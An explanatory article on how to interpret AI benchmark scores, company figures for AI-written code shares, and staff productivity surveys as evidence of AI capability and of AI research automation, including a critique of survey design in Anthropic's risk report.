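# Interpreting benchmark results and self-reported productivity metrics as evidence of AI capability

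## What the two kinds of figures are, and how a number becomes evidence

AI companies publish two kinds of figures as signs of how capable AI has become. One kind describes how much of the companies' own code AI writes and how much more their staff get done with it. The other kind is scores on tests, including contests meant for people.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models, gives an example of an internal figure in *When AI builds itself*. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. An example of a test score comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students must write out full proofs. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42 there. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve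 flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that no AI model had done this before, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both scored 35 the previous year.

A reader can accept both numbers and still not know whether AI research is moving any faster, and the answer matters. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research and development (R&D). They expect companies to use such data when writing safety frameworks (which set out the dangers a developer tests for and how it plans to respond), governments to use it when deciding what companies must report, and researchers to use it when forecasting how AI will develop.

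Exaggerated figures can push governments into hasty rules, and figures that are too low can hide a real acceleration until its effects arrive all at once. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) took the second possibility seriously in *When AI Builds AI*, after an expert workshop in July 2025. They add that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### The basic terms

A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, a stage they call post-training. Code and mathematical proofs are also text, so the same kind of model can produce both.

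A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open and change files, run the program, read the error messages and try again. Anthropic says that its staff at first copied short snippets from a chatbot into their editors, that agents later edited whole files, and that by 2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In the well-known SWE-bench, the model receives the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Models went from low single-digit scores on it to saturation in two years. A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. This often happens below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have no solution.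 A competition benchmark takes its tasks from a human contest such as the Olympiad.

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its test setup, which includes the instructions, tools, memory, time and computing budget that the testers give it. Changing the setup can change the score a lot. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) tested a fairly small model on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The post-trained model scored 291 points. With a procedure that made it generate varied solutions, evaluate them and refine them over several rounds, it scored 468. The threshold for a gold medal was 438.3, so anyone who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model could not reach gold.

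A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. Toner and colleagues point out that current systems can work only with information from their training data or that someone supplies for the task. A model without internet access therefore cannot have memorised a problem that appeared after its cutoff. It may have memorised older problems, so the tester has to check.

### Four quantities that one headline can merge

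Within two sentences, Fortune's (2026) article on Anthropic's publication went from the 80% share of code, to engineers shipping about eight times as much code as before, to a trajectory towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successors. This kind of coverage is common in news about AI. Anthropic did make all three statements, but they concern different quantities, and a complete picture needs a fourth, the test score.

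| Quantity | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do under test | Benchmark score | 42 out of 42 at the Mathematical Olympiad |
| What people use it for | AI-written share: the percentage of some body of code attributed to AI | More than 80% of the lines merged at Anthropic |
| How much more people produce | Coding speedup: how many times more code of the same kind a person produces per hour with AI than without it. Researcher uplift: how many times more useful work a person produces in total | A median estimate of 4 times the output, from 130 research staff at Anthropic in March 2026 |
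| How fast AI research advances | R&D speedup: how many times faster an organisation's AI research advances because of AI, given its computing power and other limits | No direct count. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed score |

A rise in one of these quantities does not necessarily produce an equal rise in the next. People take time to adopt what a model can already do, which is why Toner and colleagues call benchmarks leading indicators and information about use inside companies a trailing one. Information about use describes real work. Benchmarks are easier to reproduce, but they test models in artificial conditions, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how directly scores turn into productivity once people have to fit the model into an actual job.

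There is better data on how use affects output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task tickets and calendar entries. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the economists could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. Coding productivity rose, but the amount of software the firms produced did not rise as much. With coding agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Anthropic reports the same bottleneck in its own work.

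More software also does not necessarily mean faster AI research, because research needs computing power for experiments and somebody to decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic says public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development, and gives this as its reason for publishing internal data. Its code figures are more direct evidence of that speedup than a contest score is, but they cover only the coding part of the work.

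### From the number to the conclusion

Getting from a published figure to a claim about AI takes several steps, and it is best to check them in order because a fault in an early step makes all the later ones unreliable.

The first step in interpreting a figure is to identify what was counted. Anthropic's 80% is a share of lines merged to production. The company's leaders have also said that Claude writes 90% or more of its code, which is compatible with the 80% because their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Interpreting a contest score requires knowing whether it was earned by a general model or by a system that its developers built for that contest.

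The next question is whether the count is correct. Anthropic's method of attributing lines has gaps, and the lines it does not credit to Claude include auto-generated code that no person typed either, so the company considers its 80% figure conservative. Test scores can be too low because of a mistake in the answer key, or too high because a lenient grader accepted a flawed proof.

A correct count can still come from an unfair sample. This is called a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the observed people, tasks, attempts or results are not representative. Chan and colleagues note that organisations with strong scores will tend to share them for marketing and recruiting, while weak results may go unreported. Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. It has a similar effect, because problems the model was trained on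 are a poor sample of those it will be given later.

Validity is the degree to which a figure measures what people say it measures. Lines of code measure quantity but not quality, so Anthropic thinks its eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Benchmarks capture little of the unclear objectives, long projects, coordination with other work and messy feedback that real research involves. Chan and colleagues conclude that raw scores can show AI getting closer to automating research without showing how far it still has to go.

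Even a valid measure of a real ability may not support a larger claim. Skill at coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was slowing it down. Anthropic judges that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in choosing goals. How much a coding figure matters for the pace of research depends on how much time each of these activities takes.

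A fault in any of these steps leaves the conclusion unsupported, but doesn't make it false. For example, critics who find that a benchmark is contaminated learn that the score is poor evidence, but very little about what the model can do.

### How far a figure should move belief

Evidence comes in degrees, and the likelihood ratio expresses them. It compares how probable a figure is if a claim is true with how probable the same figure is if the claim is false:

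likelihood ratio = P(figure, if the claim is true) ÷ P(figure, if the claim is false)

The figure is evidence for the claim if the ratio is above 1, evidence against it if the ratio is below 1, and no evidence either way if the ratio is 1. Multiplying the prior odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) by the ratio gives the updated odds.

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a company announces that AI writes 80% of its code, and a reader wants to know whether AI has at least doubled the pace of the company's research. If it has, such an announcement is very likely, say 95%. If it has not, the announcement is still likely, say 80%, because engineers may well use AI to write code while their projects wait for computing power, review or a decision about what to try next. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. If the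 reader first thought there was a 30% chance that the pace had at least doubled, the odds were 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives 0.51, or a probability of 34%. The announcement raises the reader's estimate by only four percentage points because it was nearly as likely if the pace had not doubled.

The same announcement also bears on a more modest claim, that the company's engineers have handed most of their coding to AI. Suppose the announcement has a 90% chance of appearing if this claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false, perhaps because of an odd counting rule. The ratio is 18, which raises a prior belief of 30% to 89%. A figure's strength as evidence therefore depends on the claim being tested.

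The probabilities have to account for every way the figure could have become public. If a company runs many tests and publishes only the flattering results, a flattering result was likely whether or not the claim was true, and the ratio falls towards 1. Disappointing results also have to be judged by how likely they would be if the claim were true. The model that scored 291 in informatics was capable of gold but still got that score under that test setup, so the score was weaker evidence against the capability than it appeared.

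Toner and colleagues describe a dispute in which the likelihood ratio seems to stay near 1. Workshop participants with strong views fell roughly into two camps. The first expected AI research to automate quickly and lead to very advanced systems, and the second expected slower progress and an early plateau. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, the first camp can argue that each automated task helps to automate the next. The second can argue that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so progress on them only brings the next obstacle closer. A rising share is consistent with both views, so observing one does little to decide between them. The participants still thought it highly valuable to collect better indicators.

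The ratio can also change over time. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. They find ways to raise the number without improving what it was meant to measure, so a high number becomes more likely even when the claim it supports is false.

Anthropic says that it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one obvious motive for padding the code. Developers often openly aim to raise contest scores, however. Ginsburg assembled 22,000 programming problems for training, and post-training raised the smaller model's score on the 2025 contest from 130 points to 291 before any change to the test setup. A larger system, specialised for the contest, outscored the best human at the 2026 Olympiad, 535.4 to 498.27, under the contestants' own limits on time, internet access and submissions. That result is strong evidence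 that such training produces real skill at contest programming, but much weaker evidence that a model has become a better software engineer in general, since training aimed at contests could raise the score whether or not the wider ability had improved.

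## Find out what a share of AI-written code counts

An AI-written share is the amount of code that somebody credits to AI divided by the total amount they chose to include. Changing what counts toward either amount can more than double the share.

*Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's code completion tool, which suggests how to continue the code that a programmer is typing. Over four weeks in March 2025, AI suggestions made up 28.7% of all characters added to the code, including text that programmers pasted in. Excluding pasted text raised the share to 70.6%. These percentages imply that out of every 100 characters, about 29 came from AI, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting.

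Both percentages are correct. The higher one is the AI share of newly written code, and the lower one is the AI share of everything that went into the files. Even the lower one may undercount AI output, because code copied from a chatbot counts as pasted text under this definition.

The same choice can mislead anyone who draws a trend from headlines. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported an AI share of 50% of characters in June 2024, excluding pastes. In October 2024 Google said that AI generated about a quarter of its code, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. AI use at Google is very unlikely to have halved over the summer. If pastes made up half of all characters, including them in the total would lower the share from 50% to 25%, so a change of counting rule could explain the whole drop.

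### What to ask of any percentage

The unit counted, such as lines or pull requests, matters most. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review before it is merged into the shared codebase. Anthropic's usage dashboard for customers of Claude Code, its coding agent, labels a pull request as assisted if at least one line in it came from Claude Code. If Claude Code wrote one line in each of ten 100-line pull requests, it assisted 100% of the pull requests but wrote 1% of the lines.

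The share also depends on how far code must get before it counts. The same dashboard has one count for lines that users accepted from Claude Code and another for lines that they merged. A programmer who accepts 50 lines, deletes 45 and merges the rest adds 50 to the first count and 5 to the second. A stricter count would include only code that was still in use months later. None of the well-known company figures does this, although *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) cites data from the analytics firm GitClear on rising churn, which is code that programmers rewrite or delete soon after adding it.

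Some code never gets merged. A researcher may ask an agent for a short script, run it once and throw it away. AI writes a great deal of this code, so including it raises AI's share. Including generated files usually lowers the share, because they add to the total although neither a person nor a language model wrote them. Ordinary software tools produce these files automatically, for example to record the exact version of every component that a program uses.

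The share also depends on how a company decides that AI wrote a line. It can compare the merged code with logs of what the AI wrote. Anthropic's dashboard takes each merged line, ignores differences in spacing and capital letters, and looks for a match in what Claude Code wrote in the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it. If a developer has changed the code by more than 20%, the dashboard doesn't count it as Claude Code's. Another company could reasonably credit the AI with half of such code, or all of it.

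In surveys, developers estimate the share themselves. Their estimates rely on memory, and the result is normally an average across developers that ignores how much code each one merged. Suppose one developer merges 900 lines, 90% of them written by AI, and another merges 100 lines, 10% of them written by AI. The average of their answers is 50%, but AI wrote 820 of the 1,000 lines, or 82%. If the heaviest users of AI also merge the most code, a survey will give a lower share than a log would, even when everyone answers accurately.

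### The published figures

Google's best-known figure is from *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), in which chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote in April that 75% of all new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. He did not say whether the 75% refers to characters, lines or changes.

OpenAI's figure is even less clearly defined. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in spring 2026 that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code, and added that it was hard to know what percentage was not AI-written. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) notes that this could mean AI wrote 80% of the lines or had some part in 80% of the coding work. According to the article, the second reading fits Brockman's remark better. Under that reading, a function typed by a programmer would count in full even if AI had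 only finished one line of it.

Figures from outside the AI companies are lower. The software analytics company DX surveys developers at more than 500 organisations about their merged code. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) puts the average AI-generated share at 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% a quarter earlier, and at 30.8% among people who use AI tools daily. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, got an average of 42% from 979 respondents, but it asked about code that AI "generated or significantly assisted", and everyone in its survey had used AI at work in the past year. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites that result along with a survey by the software company New Relic, which asked 200 managers in the United States about their whole organisations. Two thirds of them said AI generated or significantly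 refactored between 51% and 75% of the code.

The most recent share comes from JetBrains, which makes programming editors. According to its annual developer survey, which Cross reported on in October 2026, 47% of new code is AI-generated. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, November 2026) covers a study that counted teams. A team counts even if its product contains only one AI-written function, so "nearly all" is compatible with almost any share of the code.

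| Figure | Period | What it counts | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: 50%, then 75% | Autumn 2025, April 2026 | "New code" that engineers approved; unit not given | Not given | Google |
| Anthropic: more than 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged to production | Software attribution, with gaps | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's leaders: 90% or more | Public statements | All code, including scripts and experiments | Leaders' estimates | Anthropic |
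| OpenAI: about 80% | Spring 2026 | Either lines or work in which AI had a part | President's remark | The Next Web |
| DX: 27.4%, or 30.8% among daily users | First quarter of 2026 | Merged code | Developers' own estimates | DX |
| Sonar: 42% | Work done in 2025 | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted | Developers' own estimates | EconoTimes |
| JetBrains: 47% | 2026 survey | New code | Developer survey | Cross |

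Averaging the figures in this table would produce a meaningless number. Google's 75% and DX's 27.4% could both be right, because Google builds its own models and programming tools, while DX's respondents work at hundreds of ordinary organisations. DX thinks most of those teams had not yet changed how they work to suit the stronger models of late 2025. Its evidence is that the share rose most among daily users, who were the most likely to have adapted. The low figure may therefore reflect teams' habits more than what the models could do.

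A series from one organisation is easier to interpret than a comparison between several, provided that the organisation kept the same counting rule throughout. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives Google's figures as 25%, 50% and 75%. If the rule did stay the same, the step from 50% to 75% is bigger than it looks, because the number of AI-written lines for each human-written line rose from one to three, and the total per human-written line doubled from two to four. That could mean that Google's engineers typed as much as before and the company produced twice as much code, or that output stayed level and they typed half as much, since either would give a share of 75%.

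### Why Anthropic calls its 80% conservative

Anthropic gives more detail about its figure than the other AI companies do. It names two flaws in a footnote, gaps in attribution and generated files in the total, and both lower the share.

The effect could be large. Suppose the software credits Claude with 80 of 100 merged lines and, to use invented numbers, ordinary tools generated 8 of the other 20. Excluding those 8 lines raises Claude's share to 80 out of 92, or 87%. If the software also missed 4 lines that Claude wrote, the share is 84 out of 92, or 91%. Corrections of this size would bring the 80% into line with the leaders' 90%, even without counting throwaway scripts.

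Anthropic has not said how big the corrections are, or how it treats lines that a person and Claude both worked on. The matching rules of its customer dashboard may not apply to its own figure. The dashboard leaves generated files out of the total, but Anthropic's own total includes some, according to its footnote.

An earlier figure from Anthropic used a wider definition. In January 2026, *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* stated that the company's teams wrote 70–90% of their code "with Claude Code assistance". Comparing this range with the later 80% cannot show whether the share rose or stayed the same between January and May, because code counts as AI-assisted more easily than as AI-written, and the range described differences between teams.

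### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. About seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI was now writing 90% of all code there, Amodei said it was on many teams, but not uniformly.

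Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examines whether the forecast came true. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, interpreted the forecast generously, as a claim about Anthropic alone and not about all programmers. It counted the kind of code that employees write or might otherwise have written, measured by what they merge. It excluded one-off scripts and the large amounts of code that models produce during their own training. It included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as a person might have written that sort of code.

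By this standard, Redwood judged the forecast false. It believed AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. If every useful script was included, it thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Redwood had no access to Anthropic's logs and based these estimates on public statements and private conversations, including some with employees. Its judgment is also supported by Amodei's statement, a month before the Benioff interview, that the share was "70, 80, 90%", since the bottom of that range is well short of the forecast.

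Redwood also calculated that if "three to six months" meant an even chance by about four and a half months, Amodei was implying roughly a 65% chance by six months. Redwood now expected 90% to take between nine and fifteen months. Fourteen months after the forecast, near the end of that range, Anthropic reported more than 80% of merged lines and had still not reported 90%. That count was uncorrected, and the corrections described above could put the true share above 90%. Amodei was wrong about the date, but the share still rose very fast, from about 50% to more than 80% in about seven months.

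People misread the forecast in the other direction too. Amodei complained that some thought it had failed because Anthropic had not dismissed 90% of its engineers, but the forecast never implied that it would. He had said in the original interview that programmers would still need to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions.

Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the number officially and state exactly what it included. It would trust precise statements in the company's formal documents, but not offhand remarks by an executive with an interest in the answer. The footnoted 80% figure meets much of that request. But the offhand claim is still being repeated. In 2026, The Next Web wrote that Amodei had said AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code, without including the qualification about teams.

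### Eight times as many lines

The eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code is recent. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, reports that the rate was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

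The baseline needs checking because Anthropic gives it as 2021–2025 in the introduction and as 2024 in the main text. Output was flat until the end of 2024, so a 2024 baseline gives the same multiple as a 2021–2024 baseline. Including 2025, when output was already rising, would raise the baseline and lower the multiple.

The figure is also an average over "active contributors", which Anthropic defines as everyone who authored a change in the previous twelve months. An average can rise because a few people produce far more. If nine of ten contributors wrote as much as before and the tenth wrote 71 times as much, the average would be 8 times the old level. The average can also move when the group changes. Sales staff who begin to write small programs with Claude pull it down, and occasional contributors who stop push it up. Kwa considers a large shift from changes in the group unlikely. For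 such changes alone to produce an eightfold rise, about seven out of every eight contributors would have to have written almost nothing before and then dropped out of the count.

Counting pull requests gives a much smaller increase. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that the number of pull requests merged per engineer per day had grown by 67% as staff took up Claude Code. If that figure has the same baseline as Kwa's 2.5-fold increase for the previous quarter, the average pull request had become about one and a half times as long. Longer pull requests may do more, or they may do the same thing with more code.

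Anthropic already discounts the eightfold figure as a measure of productivity. Kwa considers wordier code a serious possibility but doubts that it explains most of the recent rise. AI was already writing most of the code by late 2025, when output was at 2.5 times, and Kwa says later models were not much wordier. So the later rise to 8 times must have come mainly from something else, possibly extra code of little value. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a tool for drawing how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, which nobody would have built by hand. Estimating how much faster research goes with 8 times the code requires a separate calculation.

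### Two teams with the same share

Suppose that two teams each used to write 100 lines of code a week by hand. Both adopt AI.

| | Human lines | AI lines | Total | AI-written share | Volume against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80% | 1 times |
| Team B | 160 | 640 | 800 | 80% | 8 times |

Both teams can announce that AI writes 80% of their code, but only Team B produces more code. The share depends on the ratio of AI lines to human lines, not the total, so readers also need the volume to know whether output has grown.

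Even the volume of code doesn't measure its value. Team B's 700 extra lines might produce charts that nobody opens. They might also resemble the more than 800 fixes that Anthropic reports Claude produced in April 2026. Those fixes cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. Team A may have gained more than its flat volume suggests. If checking 80 AI-written lines takes less time than writing them, its engineers have more time for design and testing. If checking takes longer, the team has lost time but still reports 80%.

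Team B's proportions are close to Anthropic's, which allows a rough test of the claim that the 80% is conservative. With 8 times the volume and at most 20% of it not credited to Claude, the uncredited lines could total 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers with coding agents are unlikely to type 60% more by hand than they did without them. If they type no more than in 2024, handwritten code is at most one line in eight, or 12.5%. The rest of the uncredited code would have to be generated files or lines by Claude that the software missed, as Anthropic says.

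### The case for the metric, and the case against

Once the software is in place, a company can easily compute the AI-written share of its code every day for years without disturbing anyone's work. Redwood criticizes the metric but thinks that AI's share of merged lines has some predictive value and is worth tracking because the overall speedup is much harder to measure.

The number of lines committed is also somewhat related to the amount of work done. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared the lines that one technical staff member committed each day in January with an AI model's estimates of how long that day's tasks would have taken without AI. The line counts explained about 46% of the variation in the estimates, much more than an unrelated measure would have, though the data cover only one person over one month.

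A high share of AI-written merged code is evidence of adoption and trust, because engineers have to work with the code they merge, and at Google they also approve it. When Anthropic's share rose from the low single digits to more than 80% in little over a year, its staff had clearly changed how they write code. The share can also understate how much engineers rely on AI, since much of the help they get adds no lines of code. *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's DORA research programme on software teams, analysed 1,110 comments by Google engineers about AI tools. Most concerned code generation, looking up information, code review and testing, and only code generation reliably adds to an AI-written share.

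The main objection is that the share can rise with little gain in output, as it did for Team A. When AI was helping to generate 30% of Google's new code, Google estimated that engineering speed had increased by 10%. Redwood guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers there would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. A reader of Redwood's post replied that, for merged code, a gain that small would require a large drop in quality, since developers are responsible for what they submit. The reader would be surprised by anything below a fourfold gain. The two disagree about how much low-value code gets through review, which the share doesn't measure.

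The share is also easy to raise. TechSpot reports that Google ties the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases, and Semafor reports that Meta was aiming for a share similar to Google's by the middle of 2026. Redwood suspects that some of the use at Anthropic comes from staff trying out their own company's product. Engineers can raise the share without cheating, by asking an agent for a two-line fix they would otherwise have typed themselves.

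Every organisation in the table of published figures sells coding tools or products for measuring and checking code. Anthropic announced its range of 70–90% in the same post that introduced a tool for customers to measure their own share, and its documentation recommends using the tool to show that Claude Code is worth the money. Brockman spoke while OpenAI was raising very large sums and preparing to go public. Such interests weaken a high figure as evidence, but they don't always determine what a company publishes. DX published its figure even though the rise was smaller than it had expected.

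The share also becomes less informative as it nears 100%. Anthropic's code volume per engineer more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, but its share of AI-written code was already above half, so that share could not have doubled. Companies that now report 80% can report an increase of at most 20 percentage points, however much their models improve.

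## Judge what staff and AI raters say about productivity

Counting code doesn't measure how useful it is, so AI companies also ask their staff how much more they get done with AI. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also published ratings by AI models that read records of the work and judged how much of it AI did or how well it went.

### Why people find the question hard

Staff who are asked how much more they produce with AI have to compare what they produced with what they imagine they would have produced without it. An engineer who used an agent throughout March knows what got done that month, but has to imagine such things as how long each bug would have taken to find without AI and which jobs nobody would have started.

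The engineer also has to decide what "more" means. It can mean speed, which compares the time the tasks took with the time they would have taken without AI. It can also mean value, which is how useful the finished work is to the team. Speed and value come apart when AI changes which tasks people take on. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends 4 hours of a working week building a small website with AI, when building it by hand would have taken 30 times as long. If AI made no difference to the other 90% of the week, the gain in speed is:

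(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9

The researcher can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But without AI, the researcher would not have spent 120 hours on the website and would have used the 4 hours for something else. If the website was worth about as much as that other work, the week produced about as much value as a week without AI.

The answer also depends on which list of tasks the researcher has in mind. The gain is 3.9 on the tasks done with AI, but there may be none on the tasks the researcher would have done anyway. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys have used the first list, which would inflate their answers. Researcher uplift counts useful work, so value is closer to it than speed is, but people find value harder to estimate.

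### What 349 technical workers reported

METR surveyed 349 technical workers about speed and value between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median answer on speed was 3x, and the medians for three differently worded questions on value ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

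In the first of three questions about value, METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It then asked how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. METR designed the first and third questions to mirror each other, so anyone who answered "two months" should also have answered "half". METR was surprised that the answers differed noticeably. Wording therefore matters a lot even when the respondents and the intended quantity stay the same, since 1.4 times means 40% more value and 2 times means 100% more.

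METR also asked respondents to answer one of the value questions for other years. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The last figure is a forecast, which METR hopes to compare with what the same people report in a later survey.

To find careless answers, METR gave respondents points for contradictions, such as reporting more experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind, or a large gain on one measure and a loss on another. It removed 10 of the original 359 respondents. Only about a third of respondents received no points, but changing how strict the filter was did not affect most of METR's central results, though it did affect the median for speed.

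People who pass these checks have given fairly coherent answers, but those answers can still be wrong. Someone who wrongly believes that AI has doubled the value of their work can answer every question consistently with that belief. In METR's early 2025 trial, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by an average of 40 percentage points.

METR looked more closely at seven people who reported gains of at least 10 times on two or more value measures. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. Another respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value.

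METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected their answers because they knew about the trial, they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well than other people's. METR weakly favors the first explanation, which would mean that most other respondents overestimated their gains.

The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while its own staff and their contacts responded much more often. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and Claude Code users tended to report larger gains. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI users felt a large benefit in early 2026, but weaker evidence of how large it was. The gap between speed and value is the survey's most useful result for interpreting other surveys, because the same people gave both answers.

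METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. It also asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit when an employee becomes more productive.

### Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff

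In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams. Respondents compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, with what they would have produced without any AI model, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". The median estimate was about 4 times as much output with the model.

The condition about projects should exclude the researcher's website, because nobody would have built it without AI. But the condition helps only if respondents apply it, and Anthropic says that many may not have thought carefully about such details. Anthropic also cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains. It expects the true figure was somewhat lower than 4, but still thinks it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster. Redwood Research has argued against taking the fourfold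 figure at face value.

METR's survey allows a rough estimate of how much lower the gain in value might be. Its median value gains were between 47% and 67% of its median speed gain. If Anthropic's staff answered in terms of speed and the same proportions hold, a gain of 4 times in speed would correspond to about 1.9 to 2.7 times in value. Anthropic's researchers had a newer model than most of METR's respondents and do different work, so the proportions could easily differ. The calculation also assumes that staff judge their speed gain accurately. If they overestimate it, the true gain in value would be even lower.

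### A survey of 16 that could understate capability

Anthropic used another staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of its automated tests of the model's autonomy had saturated, so it relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

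METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, although a 45% chance would be alarming. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

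METR also thought the framing could push answers down. The title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards, and the opening text said staff answers would help rule it in or out. The main question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 respondents first chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the people who had given the lowest answer, so the follow-up could reduce the number of worrying answers but was unlikely to increase it. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

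One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that fifteen participants gave answers below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and one never answered directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

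The small sample would have limited the survey even with better questions. If 18% of all research staff believed that the model met the threshold, a random group of fifteen would have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). The survey therefore could not rule out that a sizeable minority of staff held this belief.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests had found limits to what the model could do, and months of public use had produced no credible report of it automating a field of research. METR also pointed out that the question about replacing a researcher missed an important possibility, which is that research might speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

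The faults in the 16-person survey would make AI look less capable, while the likely errors in the poll of 130 would make it look more useful. Both came from Anthropic within a few weeks of each other. Readers therefore cannot correct for a company's interests by always lowering its figures. They have to look at how each question was likely to influence the answers.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

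In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced the R&D Automation Index. The index estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude carries out, relying on AI ratings instead of staff estimates. The paper also gives figures on how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

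To build the index, Anthropic sampled weeks of staff members' work from July 2026, using work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped the resulting 15,000 or so tasks into a tree with 542 nodes, from broad areas of work down to specific kinds of task. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says that 378 of the nodes were at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model read the findings and assigned a level of automation.

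The levels come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. In what it called a first attempt, Epoch had listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated, from 0 to 5, how far current AI automated each one. On Anthropic's version of the scale, AI plays no part at AL0 and assists or collaborates with people at the middle levels. At AL4 it leads, completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise, and at AL5 it works without human involvement.

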